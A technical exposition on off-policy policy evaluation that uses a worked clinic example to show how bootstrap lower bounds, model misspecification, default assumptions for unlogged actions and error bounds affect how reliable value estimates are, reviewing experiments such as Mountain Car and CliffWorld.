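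Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, compared resampling episodes (whole trajectories) with resampling individual transitions on Cliff Walking, a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They used 10,000 resamples and simulated the true distribution of the estimation error. Resampling episodes reproduced that distribution closely, while resampling transitions gave an irregular and wrong one. Even when they resampled episodes, their intervals were too narrow if the log contained only ten episodes, and they recommend the method for logs of more than 50.

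*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transition probabilities and rewards by counting, then uses the fitted model to generate complete new logs under the behaviour policy. It refits the model to each generated log and builds an interval from the differences between the new estimates and the original one. The generated trajectories preserve the dependence between successive steps. The original log may consist of fragments, because the method needs only enough transitions to fit the model.

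The experiments used a two-state, ten-step task and a version of Cliff Walking with random movements. The logs came from a different policy than the one being evaluated. The table gives the share of two-sided, nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value, followed by their average width.

| Task and number of trajectories | Generated from the model | Resampled trajectories | Resampled transitions |
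|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state, 50 | 89%, 2.13 | 91%, 2.98 | 93%, 3.29 |
| Two-state, 100 | 93%, 1.36 | 92%, 1.53 | 93%, 1.77 |
| Two-state, 1,000 | 95%, 0.39 | 95%, 0.39 | 94%, 0.39 |
| Cliff Walking, 50 | 72%, 687 | 93%, 944 | 99%, 2,370 |
| Cliff Walking, 100 | 86%, 96 | 99%, 67 | 100%, 264 |
| Cliff Walking, 500 | 95%, 3.5 | 93%, 3.5 | 95%, 3.5 |

On the two-state task, generated logs gave narrower intervals in small samples with similar coverage. The percentages come from only 100 repetitions, so differences of two or three points mean little. On Cliff Walking with 50 trajectories, the intervals missed the true value in 28% of cases, and they were hundreds of points wide in a task where the penalty for a fall is 50 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method consistently outperforms trajectory resampling in small off-policy samples, but the Cliff Walking results don't support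 that. With 500 trajectories or more, the choice of method made little difference on either task.

The method applies only to finite sets of states and actions, and it requires weak positivity, the minimum condition on coverage. In this setting, a table of counts can represent any transition probabilities, so the model class contains the true model. If the model were misspecified, the bootstrap would also generate its new logs from the wrong model.

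### When the bootstrap is valid

Kostrikov and Nachum prove three theorems about the direct method with a bootstrap. All three assume bounded rewards and, as above, independent transitions.

The interval is asymptotically correct under strict data coverage (their Theorem 1). Strict coverage means that, for some ε > 0, every state-action pair the evaluation policy can reach makes up more than a share ε of the logged data. The error in the coverage probability then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, for one-sided bounds as well. The clinic meets this condition because the rarest combination, a severe patient on the new treatment, makes up 10% of the log.

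With finitely many states and actions, strict coverage only requires that every relevant state-action pair have some chance of appearing in the data, but it is a severe restriction when there are infinitely many. At most 1/ε pairs can each make up more than a share ε of the data, so the evaluation policy could reach only finitely many pairs. The condition can therefore fail when the state includes a continuous measurement, such as a patient's blood pressure.

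Theorem 2 shows that the proof does not work under a weaker condition common in earlier work, that the importance weights have an upper bound. In the counterexample, the process moves from a starting state to one of infinitely many others, the nth with probability proportional to 1/n². There is only one policy, and the log comes from it, so all the weights equal 1. But every finite log omits most of the states, and the model has to use a default reward for each missing state. When a missing state is first recorded, the observed reward replaces the default and the estimate jumps.

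The proof of Theorem 1 requires an estimate that changes smoothly with the data (Hadamard differentiability), but in the counterexample no amount of data makes the estimate smooth. The proof therefore doesn't apply, though the interval may still be valid. Kostrikov and Nachum acknowledge that nobody knows in general which conditions the bootstrap needs.

Hao and colleagues extend the theory to logs of dependent steps and to fitted Q-evaluation with linear functions of chosen features. This method can handle continuous states, and it needs data that vary in every feature, which is easier than covering every state. But the theorem assumes a form of Bellman completeness, so the function class must contain the true Q-function. They also tried neural networks on a sepsis simulator with 100 to 500 episodes and got plausible confidence regions, but their theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

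### A correct interval for the wrong number

To remove the jumps, Kostrikov and Nachum blend the observed frequencies with a fixed prior guess. For a reward r after action a in state s, the regularised model uses

( d(s, a, r) + κ · prior(r | s, a) ) / ( d(s, a) + κ ),

where d is a share of the logged data and κ > 0 sets the strength of the prior. The same formula applies to transitions. A rare state-action pair now starts near the prior and moves gradually towards its observed frequencies as its share of the log rises, so the estimate is smooth even with poor coverage.

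Theorem 3 states that, without any coverage assumption, the bootstrap interval for this regularised estimate is asymptotically correct for the value that the regularised model would give with unlimited data. In general, that value differs from V(π_e). The strict coverage assumption in Theorem 1 makes the estimate smooth and ensures that it equals the policy value with unlimited data. Regularisation makes the estimate smooth without that assumption, but does not ensure that it equals the policy value.

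In the clinic, suppose the prior recovery probability is 0.5 for every combination and κ = 0.1. Severe patients on the new treatment make up 0.1 of the log, so the model's recovery probability for them tends to (0.02 + 0.05) / 0.2 = 0.35 instead of the true 0.2. For mild patients on the new treatment, it tends to 0.74 instead of 0.8. The estimate for "new for all" therefore approaches 0.545, although the true value is 0.50. A larger log doesn't reduce this bias, because κ is added to each combination's share of the log, not to its number of patients.

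With 1,000 records, a typical nominal 95% lower bound is 0.52, and about nine bounds in ten would lie above the true value. The bounds exceed 0.545 in about 5% of logs, consistent with the theorem. Regularisation also reverses the order of the policies, since the estimate for "standard for all" approaches 0.52 instead of 0.60. A pessimistic prior, under which nobody recovers, would move the estimate for "new for all" to 0.37, making the bound loose but safe.

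In experiments with simulated robots, Kostrikov and Nachum regularised their neural networks with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Without it, some intervals for fitted Q-evaluation were so far off that they fell outside the plotted range. Weight decay made the intervals much more stable, but some still missed the true value on HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged robot learns to run. Kostrikov and Nachum attribute these misses to the regularisation.

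In their appendix, Hanna and colleagues prove a more general version of Theorem 3, which covers any model whose estimated rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly enough with the data, with or without a prior. The misspecified clinic model, in which recovery depends only on treatment, meets this condition. With unlimited data, it estimates the value of "new for all" as 0.68, so its bootstrap interval is asymptotically correct for that number. For misspecified models like this one, Hanna and colleagues propose a second bootstrap that uses a weighted doubly robust estimator.

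The spread of the refitted estimates doesn't reveal the misspecification. With 100 records, the misspecified model's estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.066, compared with 0.077 for the correct model, so the wrong model looks slightly more precise. Bias correction doesn't help either, because it relies on a difference between the original estimate and the average of the refitted ones, and here both are close to 0.68. Each resampled log still contains the severity column, which would reveal the mistake, but the bootstrap refits the same two recovery probabilities without using it.

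## How a wrong model pushes the bound too high or too low

The clinic's misspecified model has one recovery probability per treatment, regardless of severity. Maximum likelihood sets each probability to the share of logged patients on that treatment who recovered. Because the doctors prefer the new treatment for mild cases, four in five patients who receive it have mild cases, and the recovery rate on the new treatment approaches 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 as the log grows. Four in five patients on the standard treatment have severe cases, so the recovery rate on that treatment approaches 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

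The analyst then applies these rates to everybody. The prediction for "new for all" is 0.68, but the true value is 0.50. The prediction for "standard for all" is 0.42, but the true value is 0.60. The model bias is therefore +0.18 for "new for all" and −0.18 for "standard for all".

### The number a wrong model converges to

Fitting a model means choosing the parameters θ that minimise an average loss over the log, such as the squared error or the negative log-likelihood. As the log grows, this average approaches its expectation under the behaviour policy. Under mild conditions, the fitted parameters then approach the minimiser of that expectation:

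θ* = argmin over θ of E_πb[ loss(θ; s, a, r, s′) ].

Statisticians call θ* the pseudo-true parameter, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification". With maximum likelihood, θ* gives the distribution in the model class that is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Huber (1967) and White (1982) with proving that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to θ*.

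The value estimate converges to the evaluation policy's value in the model with parameters θ*. The model bias b is that limit minus V(π_e).

The expectation that defines θ* weights each state and action by how often the behaviour policy produces it. Two clinics with the same patients, treatments and wrong model can therefore have different limits if they assign treatments differently. In the example, the probability of recovery is 0.6 higher for mild patients than for severe ones on either treatment. If a share m of a treatment's recipients are mild, its limit minus its true value is 0.6 × (m − 0.5).

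| Doctors give the new treatment to | Limit for "new for all" | Limit for "standard for all" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of mild, 20% of severe | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 53% of mild, 47% of severe | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 50% of mild, 50% of severe | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20% of mild, 80% of severe | 0.32 | 0.78 |

If the doctors ignore severity, the model that ignores severity is unbiased for both policies. If they reserve the new treatment for severe cases, the biases change sign.

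*JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) simulates debt collectors who behave like the doctors in the last row. They contact difficult borrowers more intensively, for reasons that are partly missing from the log. Estimates from the log put the value of visiting every borrower about a fifth too low, and 44% too low when the hidden factors were strongest. Estimates for a policy of sending text messages had no detectable error. The underestimates come from a missing variable rather than a poor model class, but they arise in the same way. Field visits look ineffective because collectors make them to people who are unlikely to pay.

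The best fit of a wrong model also depends on which region the data cover. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example with doses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The average response is six times the square of the dose, and the analyst fits a straight line. If the log contains the doses up to 0.5 equally often, the best line has a slope of 3. If it contains only the doses from 0.6 upwards, the slope is 9.6. (The paper prints slopes of 4 and 15, which don't match its stated curve, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A model with a squared term would recover the same curve from either log.

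The sign of the error can depend on the evaluation policy. The line fitted to low doses predicts too high a response at dose 0.2 (0.40, where the true average is 0.24) and too low a response at dose 1 (2.8, where the true average is 6).

### Valid for the fitted quantity or for the policy value

With 100 records at the clinic, about 95% of the nominal 95% lower bounds for "new for all" lie below the fitted quantity, 0.68, but only about 14% lie below the policy's actual value, 0.50.

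Some researchers aim for the fitted quantity on purpose. Leiner and colleagues study logs from bandit algorithms, which change their treatment probabilities as results come in. With a wrong model, the best-fitting parameters then change with every change in the probabilities, so the analyst has no fixed number to estimate. Leiner and colleagues solve this by choosing a fixed evaluation policy and defining the target as the parameters that would fit best if that policy had produced the data:

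θ*_e = argmin over θ of E_πe[ loss(θ; s, a, r) ].

The method estimates this target by multiplying each record's loss by its importance weight. If the model is correct, any positive weights based on state and action lead to the same parameters, so the choice of weights affects only the variance. An earlier method therefore uses the square root of the importance weight to keep the variance stable. If the model is wrong, each choice of weights leads to a different limit. For "new for all" at the clinic, the limit is 0.68 without weights, 0.60 with square-root weights and 0.50 with full importance weights.

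Leiner and colleagues tested their intervals on patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, using the change in a grade of knee health over four years as the outcome. They added invented treatments with known effects and assigned them by several rules, including uniform randomisation and Thompson sampling, which picks treatments using random draws from their estimated outcomes. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the target less than 90% of the time under every rule except uniform randomisation. Two existing weighting methods needed many more patients to reach 90% coverage and never reached it under Thompson sampling. The new intervals had the right coverage throughout, although the version that splits the data was noticeably wider. The method requires known treatment probabilities that stay away from zero.

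*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports similar results for its own targets in 2,500 simulations. Its nominal 95% intervals covered them close to 95% of the time in most environments and around 90% of the time in some non-linear ones.

An interval for θ*_e isn't always an interval for V(π_e), but in one-step problems the two targets agree for many common models. If a least-squares or logistic model includes a constant term, minimising the loss under π_e makes the average prediction error under π_e zero. The limiting model can then be wrong about every patient and still give the right average, which is why full weights led to 0.50 at the clinic.

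This can fail without a constant term. Suppose the evaluation policy chooses evenly among the doses from 0.6 to 1, and the analyst fits a line through the origin. The best line under that policy has a slope of 5.09 and predicts an average response of 4.07, but the true average is 3.96. Even a perfect confidence interval for the slope therefore gives an interval around the wrong policy value. When decisions span several steps, even a constant term may not be enough, because a transition model that fits well on average can still make errors that accumulate along a trajectory.

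Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) conclude in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* that pseudo-true values are relevant to decisions only in special cases. They quote White's warning that an estimator's limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". They consider a decision-maker who has unlimited data, knows that the model may be wrong and holds prior beliefs about how. Within the class of priors they study, the decision-maker's beliefs concentrate on the pseudo-true value only if the priors treat misspecification as negligible, and small changes to the priors can undo this result.

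Their decision-maker has a harder problem than the clinic's analyst, because in their setting even unlimited data may not determine the true quantity. The clinic's log determines it because it records severity.

### How often the bound is wrong

The bias and the standard error together determine the error rate. Suppose the estimate is approximately normal around V(π_e) + b with standard error se, and the analyst subtracts 1.645 standard errors to get a nominal 95% lower bound L. Then L lies above the true value when the sampling error exceeds 1.645 se − b, so

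Pr( L > V(π_e) ) = Φ( b/se − 1.645 ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With b = 0 this gives Φ(−1.645), which is the intended 5%.

About half of the clinic's n records are for the new treatment, and the recovery rate among them approaches 0.68 as n grows. The standard error for "new for all" is therefore √(0.68 × 0.32 / (n/2)), or about 0.66/√n. For "standard for all" it is about 0.70/√n.

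| Records | "New for all": typical bound (true value 0.50) | Error rate | "Standard for all": typical bound (true value 0.60) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 34% | 0.16 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 86% | 0.31 | almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | almost 100% | 0.38 | almost 0% |

The normal approximation is rough with 20 records, but the trend is clear. For "new for all", the bound is wrong about half the time with 36 records, and more often as records are added. More data make this bound less trustworthy, contrary to the usual pattern, because they shrink the allowance for sampling error that had been offsetting the bias.

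For "standard for all", the bound is valid but never rises much above 0.42. With 1,000 records, a correct model would typically give a bound of 0.57, enough to show that the policy beats current practice, which has a value of 0.55. With the wrong model, no amount of data would show this, so the clinic would miss a real improvement.

A much smaller bias can be just as harmful in a long log. If the doctors gave the new treatment to 53% of mild and 47% of severe patients, the bias for "new for all" would be +0.018. The error rate would be about 8% with 100 records, 20% with 1,000 and 82% with 10,000. An analyst who tested the method on small simulated logs might reasonably conclude that it worked.

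The error rate depends on the size of the bias relative to the standard error. An upward bias of half a standard error raises the error rate from 5% to about 13%, a bias of one standard error to 26%, and a bias of two to 64%.

The formula also assumes that the analyst's standard error is correct, which it isn't if it leaves out the uncertainty of fitting the model. Prado and colleagues computed nominal 90% intervals for a direct method by resampling the predictions of a model fitted only once. For policies worth hundreds of dollars per decision, these intervals were about one dollar wide and contained the reference value in 1.2% of 165 runs. In the 20 runs where hidden factors had no influence on the collectors' choices, none of the intervals contained it. When Prado and colleagues refitted the model to each resample, 18 or 19 of the 20 intervals contained it.

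Misspecification can also make the usual standard-error formulas wrong. Robust "sandwich" formulas give a better standard error around the limiting value because they estimate the spread from the observed errors rather than from the model's assumptions. They correct se in the formula above, but not b.

### Every wrong model of this kind overestimates some policy

Negative bias seems like the lesser problem, but an analyst can't guarantee it by choosing a particular model class in one-step problems where the model matches the log's average, apart from a special case. The clinic model's errors show why.

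| Patients and treatment | Predicted recovery | True recovery | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, new | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Severe, new | 0.68 | 0.20 | +0.48 |
| Mild, standard | 0.42 | 0.90 | −0.48 |
| Severe, standard | 0.42 | 0.30 | +0.12 |

The errors add up to zero when weighted by their shares of the log (0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4). The same holds with unlimited data for any unweighted least-squares or logistic model with a constant term. If e(s, a) is the error and d(s) is the share of patients in state s, a policy's bias is the average of e(s, a) with states drawn from d and actions drawn from the policy. This bias is zero for the behaviour policy.

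Now take the policy that chooses, in each state, the logged action with the largest error. Its bias is

Σ d(s) · max over a of e(s, a) ≥ Σ d(s) Σ π_b(a | s) · e(s, a) = 0,

because a maximum is at least as large as an average. The two sides are equal only if, in every state, the error is the same for all the actions in the log. In that special case, the model is wrong about the patients but unbiased for every policy that uses only logged actions. Otherwise, it overestimates at least one policy and, by the same argument with a minimum, underestimates another.

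At the clinic, the model overestimates "new for all" the most and underestimates "standard for all" the most. Its estimates are unbiased for the two policies that treat mild and severe patients differently, both of which have a true value of 0.55. The model is wrong about every group, but its errors cancel under these policies. They are −0.12 and +0.12 when only mild patients get the new treatment, and −0.48 and +0.48 when only severe patients do.

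The most overestimated of the four policies has the highest predicted value but the lowest true value. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which concerns advertising systems, explains more generally that a reward model learned under one policy can be inaccurate where another policy would use it, and that the resulting bias can distort the ranking of candidate policies if it differs between them. Whether this causes harm depends on how the clinic uses the bound.

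### What to assume where the log has no data

A model can also be biased when its class contains the true model. If an action never occurs in a given state in the log, the analyst has to assume what would happen if it did. Hanna and colleagues treat this as a separate source of model bias. The analyst can choose whether the resulting error raises or lowers the bound by choosing the assumption.

Suppose the clinic uses the complete model, which has a recovery probability for each combination of severity and treatment, but the log contains no severe patients on the new treatment. If the other probabilities are correct, the estimate for "new for all" depends on the default probability the model assigns to that missing combination.

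| Assumed recovery of severe patients on the new treatment | Estimate for "new for all" (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|
| Nobody recovers | 0.40 |
| Half recover | 0.65 |
| The same share as mild patients, 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Everybody recovers | 0.90 |

Only the first default is guaranteed not to overestimate, whatever the true recovery rate. Hanna and colleagues recommend such conservative assumptions because in practice they keep the model-based bootstrap's lower bound from being too high.

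The bias usually disappears as the log grows. One patient in ten is a severe case who gets the new treatment, so about 12% of logs with 20 patients contain no such case, compared with 0.5% of logs with 50 patients and about 3 in 100,000 logs with 100. The bias remains in larger logs only if the doctors never give the new treatment to severe cases.

The default can affect the bootstrap bound even when the log contains the combination. If a log of 20 patients has two severe cases on the new treatment, about 12% of resampled logs contain neither of them. When the default is that nobody recovers, these resamples give some of the lowest estimates, and since they make up more than 5% of the list, they largely determine the bound. If the default is instead that everybody recovers, they move to the top of the list and no longer lower the bound.

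In problems with several steps, the analyst has to choose a default for the next state as well as for the reward. One simple default is that an untried action leaves the state unchanged. This "stay in place" default can be pessimistic or optimistic, depending on the task. If the agent loses a point for each step until it reaches a goal, the default lowers the estimate because untried actions leave the agent stuck. If the agent earns a point for each step that it keeps a pole upright, the default raises the estimate because untried actions never make the pole fall. In a model of sepsis care, this default would mean that an untried treatment never makes a patient worse.

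Assigning the lowest possible reward to every remaining step is pessimistic in any task, but it can make the bound very loose if the evaluation policy often reaches gaps in the data. Optimistic defaults are dangerous for a lower bound because they can push it above the policy's true value. They are useful in exploration algorithms, where they draw the agent towards actions it hasn't tried.

Regression models fill gaps by extrapolating instead of using an explicit default. Suppose the clinic's analyst assumes that the new treatment changes the recovery rate by the same amount in both groups. The log shows a change of −0.1 for mild patients, so the model predicts 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for severe patients on the new treatment. This prediction is correct because the example happens to satisfy the assumption. If the new treatment helped severe patients or harmed them more, the prediction would be wrong,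 and nothing in the log would show the error.

### The Mountain Car and CliffWorld experiments

Hanna and colleagues tested their model-based bootstrap on one task with gaps in the data and another with a wrong model class. In both, they computed 95% lower bounds from 2,000 bootstrap estimates and varied the number of logged trajectories. They compared the model-based bounds with bootstrap bounds from importance sampling.

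The first task was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to reach a goal. Each step gave a reward of −1 until the car got there. Hanna and colleagues divided position and velocity into discrete states and held each action for four updates, which shortened the task to at most 100 steps. The behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random. The evaluation policy was imperfect but reached the goal in about 35 steps.

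The model was a table of transition counts, so it could not generalise from one state and action to another. Where there was no data, it predicted that the car would stay in place. Since the car lost a point at every step, this default biased the estimates downwards. With small logs, one importance-sampling method, a per-decision self-normalised estimator, gave a tighter bound than the model-based method. The model-based bound became tighter with more data, as fewer states and actions were missing from the table.

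Across 400 datasets of each size, the model-based bound exceeded the true value far less than 5% of the time, except with extremely small logs. With only two trajectories, any of the methods could err more than 5% of the time. Hanna and colleagues note that despite its low error rate, the model-based bound was no looser than the other methods' bounds, because the model-based estimates varied so little.

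CliffWorld is a continuous task in which a point moves across a plane with cliffs towards a goal. The state is the point's position and velocity, and the actions are accelerations. The agent is penalised for its distance from the goal and the size of its actions, and heavily for falling off a cliff. Hanna and colleagues wrote a controller by hand and added random noise to its actions to make the evaluation policy. The behaviour policy was the same controller with more noise.

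The true motion was a linear function of state and action plus Gaussian noise. One model used linear regression and could represent this motion exactly. The other could not, because it used a constant and the square and cube of each state variable, but not the variable itself. The model-based bootstrap gave a tight bound from relatively few trajectories with the linear model, but with the other model the bound quickly settled at a value that was too low and stayed there as the log grew.

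The measured error rates, from 100 datasets of each size, were consistent with the allowed 5% even for the wrong model. This is weak evidence for the method because, under the error-rate formula, the error rate stays below 5% whenever b is negative, however large the bias is. Hanna and colleagues point out that positive bias would be worse because it makes the method unsafe, but their experiment doesn't include a case of it.

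The paper doesn't explain why the bias was negative. One plausible reason is that the controller suited the true motion. If a wrong model misplaces the agent, the controller's corrections no longer fit, and the simulated agent may lose time or fall off cliffs that the real one would avoid. For a policy optimised inside the wrong model, the estimate would instead be too high, since the policy could exploit the model's mistakes.

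A positively biased model could also have looked good in part of the results, because Hanna and colleagues averaged only the valid bounds. At the clinic with 100 records, the valid bounds for "new for all" average about 0.47 with the wrong model and 0.37 with the correct one, so the wrong model looks better on that measure. The problem is visible only in the wrong model's error rate, which is 86%.

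Wrong reward models also produced negative bias in two later simulations. Prado and colleagues tested a one-step problem with a true value of 0.333 and 2,000 logged decisions in each of 200 repetitions. A model that used both context and action was unbiased. When the model used only the action, like the clinic's, its estimates were too low by 0.148 on average but varied less than half as much.

The other simulation, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), evaluated a policy that always offers a promotion. With 1,000 records, the bias was −0.001 for a correct linear model and −0.072 for a misspecified one, while the spread of the estimates stayed at about 0.06. As the log grew, the misspecified model's error approached its limiting bias rather than zero. If the bias with 1,000 records had been +0.072, a nominal 95% lower bound would have exceeded the true value about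 a third of the time.

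## What training error reveals about the bias, and what it hides

An analyst can't measure the model's bias directly, because it depends on the unknown policy value, but can use the log to measure how well the model predicts outcomes. Hanna and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the bias based on this prediction error, reweighted to the situations that would arise under the evaluation policy. The limit helps explain when a learned model is trustworthy, but it is usually too loose to correct a lower bound on the policy's value.

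### From prediction error to value error

Let p(H) be the probability of trajectory H when the evaluation policy runs in the real environment, and p̂(H) its probability when the same policy runs in the model. The model bias is

V̂(π_e) − V(π_e) = Σ [ p̂(H) − p(H) ] · g(H).

Suppose every return lies between 0 and g_max. The worst case for overestimation is that all the trajectories the model makes too likely have a return of g_max and all those it makes too unlikely have a return of 0. The bias then equals g_max times the amount of probability that the model has misplaced, which is the total variation distance

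D_TV = ½ Σ | p(H) − p̂(H) |.

In general, the size of the bias is therefore at most g_max · D_TV. Total variation is hard to estimate from a log, but Pinsker's inequality limits it in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_TV ≤ √(KL / 2), where KL = Σ p(H) log( p(H) / p̂(H) ).

This divergence is an average over trajectories from the evaluation policy, while the log contains trajectories from the behaviour policy. Importance weights convert one average into the other:

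KL = E_πb[ ρ(H) log( p(H) / p̂(H) ) ].

Both p(H) and p̂(H) are products over the steps of the trajectory, and both contain the same action probabilities, which cancel in the ratio. The logarithm turns the rest into a sum:

KL = ε₀ + Σₜ E_πb[ ρₜ · ε(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Here ε₀ is the divergence between the true and modelled starting distributions, ε(s, a) is the divergence between the true and modelled next-state probabilities, and ρₜ is the importance weight up to step t.

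For trajectories of L steps with rewards between 0 and r_max, the published theorem is

|V̂(π_e) − V(π_e)| ≤ 2√2 · L · r_max · √KL.

The proof is correct but loses a factor of two in two places. It bounds the value gap by 2 · D_TV · g_max, but the 2 would be needed only if returns could be as low as −g_max. It also uses a weak form of Pinsker's inequality, with √(2KL) on the right. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives the standard form used above. With both changes, the bound becomes L · r_max · √(KL/2), a quarter of the published one.

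We can apply this to the clinic's misspecified model by treating recovery as the final state, which makes the largest possible return 1. The model has the right shares of mild and severe patients, so ε₀ is zero.

| Patients on the new treatment | True recovery | Predicted recovery | Divergence | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.036 | 0.12 |
| Severe | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.488 | 0.48 |
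| Average under "new for all" | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.262 | 0.30 |

The true bias is 0.18. The tighter limit is √(0.262/2) = 0.36. The published limit is 1.45, which is vacuous because two values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. Part of the slack comes from total variation, which adds up the sizes of the errors for mild and severe patients, even though those errors partly cancel in the policy value.

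Subtracting the limit from the model's lower bound would protect the bound against bias. Hanna and colleagues reject this because the resulting bound would be too loose, as it is for the clinic. With 1,000 records, the misspecified model's typical lower bound for "new for all" is 0.65. Subtracting 0.36 leaves 0.29, well below the 0.45 that importance sampling gives without a model.

The limits on the bias are looser for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and on each step the agent earns one point with probability 0.5, independently of the other steps. A model that sets this probability to 0.522 has a total divergence of about 0.1 and overestimates the policy's value by about 2 points. The tighter limit on this error is 22 points and the published one is 89, out of a maximum return of 100.

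### Log loss includes the noise

Nobody can compute the divergence from a log, because it contains the true probabilities. Hanna and colleagues replace it with log loss, the average of −log P̂(s′ | s, a) over the observed transitions. The two are related by

divergence = log loss − entropy,

where the entropy measures the randomness of the environment itself. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so the model with the lowest weighted log loss also has the lowest weighted divergence. If the outcomes are discrete, the entropy can't be negative, so log loss is at least as large as the divergence and the limit on the bias remains valid.

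For "new for all", the misspecified model's weighted log loss is 0.76, of which 0.50 is noise. Using log loss instead of the divergence raises the tighter limit on the bias from 0.36 to 0.62. Even a perfect model, which has no bias, has a log loss of 0.50, so the analyst could guarantee only that its bias is at most 0.50.

For continuous outcomes, the entropy can be negative, and log loss can then be smaller than the divergence. Suppose a measurement has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model's prediction is too high by 0.1. The divergence is 0.5, but the log loss is −0.38, so the formula fails because it needs the square root of a negative number. Switching to a unit a hundred times smaller raises the log loss to 4.22 but leaves the divergence unchanged. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that in continuous problems log loss approximates the divergence only up to a constant.

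Comparing two models removes the noise if both predict the same outcome. At the clinic, the complete model has a weighted log loss of 0.50, so at least 0.26 of the misspecified model's 0.76 was avoidable. Such a comparison can show that a model is wrong but can't confirm that one is right, because there might be a better model the analyst didn't try.

Jiang describes a case where comparing candidates by their loss fails. Some methods learn to compress each state into a few numbers and then predict the next compressed state, so each candidate has its own prediction target, with its own entropy. A candidate can achieve a low loss by compressing the states into something easy to predict, even if this discards information that matters for the policy's value.

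Many practical models predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the observed one, rather than using log loss. Jiang points out that a small distance doesn't imply a small total variation, so the theory above doesn't apply. A small distance still keeps the value error small if the model's value function is smooth, meaning nearby states have similar values. Smoothness holds in standard linear control problems, but it can fail near a cliff edge, where a tiny error in position decides whether the agent falls.

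Another common loss measures only how well the model predicts rewards several steps ahead, given the logged actions. In Jiang's counterexample, a wrong model has a lower loss than the true one. A medical version has two equally common types of patient and two drugs, each of which cures one type and does nothing for the other. The logged drugs were chosen at random. The true model samples a patient type at random and predicts a cure or a failure, so it is wrong half the time and its expected squared error is 1/2. The wrong model treats every patient as an intermediate type who gets half a cure from either drug, so its error is only 1/4. For the policy that gives each type the right drug, the true model correctly predicts a value of 1, but the wrong model predicts 0.5.

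### Does low weighted error mean low bias?

Hanna and colleagues conclude that a model with low importance-weighted training error has low bias, even if its class doesn't contain the truth. This is correct if "error" means the divergence, because the proof doesn't assume that the class contains the truth. For example, if the new treatment cured 51% of mild and 49% of severe patients, a model that ignored severity would be misspecified, but its bias for "new for all" would be 0.006, and the tighter limit would be 0.012.

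It is hard to tell when log loss is low enough. The value of "new for all" is 0.05 below that of current practice. To guarantee a bias smaller than this gap, the analyst would have to show that log loss exceeds the entropy by no more than 0.005 with the tighter limit, or about 0.0003 with the published one. The entropy is 0.50, so even with the tighter limit the analyst would need to know it to within 1%.

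A model with high weighted error can still be unbiased. For example, the clinic's misspecified model is unbiased for the "new for all" policy when fitted with full importance weights, even though its divergence is 0.19 and the tighter limit on its bias is 0.31.

In the CliffWorld experiment, the model without linear terms had high weighted training error. Hanna and colleagues rightly took this as a warning of bias, but the error couldn't show that the bias was negative.

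### The mean residual shows the direction

Squared error also does not show the direction of the bias, because squaring removes the signs of the errors. The misspecified model's weighted squared error exceeds the noise by 0.122 for both "new for all" and "standard for all", but its bias is +0.18 for the first policy and −0.18 for the second.

An average of the errors without squaring keeps the signs. In a one-step problem, let r̂(s, a) be the model's predicted reward. If the model has the right distribution of states, then

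E_πb[ ρ · ( r − r̂(s, a) ) ] = V(π_e) − V̂(π_e).

The weighted average of the outcomes is the true policy value, as in importance sampling, and the weighted average of the predictions is the model's estimate. Subtracting the second from the first gives the weighted mean residual, which is the model's bias with its sign reversed.

| Logged patients | Share of log | Weight | Mean outcome minus prediction | Contribution |
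|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, new treatment | 0.4 | 1.25 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Severe, new treatment | 0.1 | 5 | −0.48 | −0.24 |

The contributions add up to −0.18, so the model's estimate for "new for all" is 0.18 too high. The same calculation for "standard for all" gives +0.18. Doubly robust estimators use these residuals to correct the model.

The mean residual applies only to the policy whose weights the analyst used, and estimating it precisely takes many records. A single weighted residual for "new for all" has a standard deviation of about 1.03, compared with 0.87 for a weighted outcome. With 100 records, the standard error is about 0.10, so a bias of 0.18 could easily look like chance. With 1,000 records, the standard error falls to about 0.03 and the bias is obvious. Checking this model therefore takes about as much data as evaluating the policy by importance sampling.

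Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, make the general point that estimating a method's error "is itself an off-policy evaluation problem". They conclude that this rules out cross-validation, the standard way to compare models in supervised learning.

Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, disagree, arguing that ordinary cross-validation also compares predictions with noisy observations and that averaging deals with the noise. Their method randomly splits the log many times. On each split, it uses one part to compute each candidate estimate and the other to compute an unbiased estimate, for example by importance sampling. It then chooses the candidate with the smallest average squared difference from the unbiased estimate.

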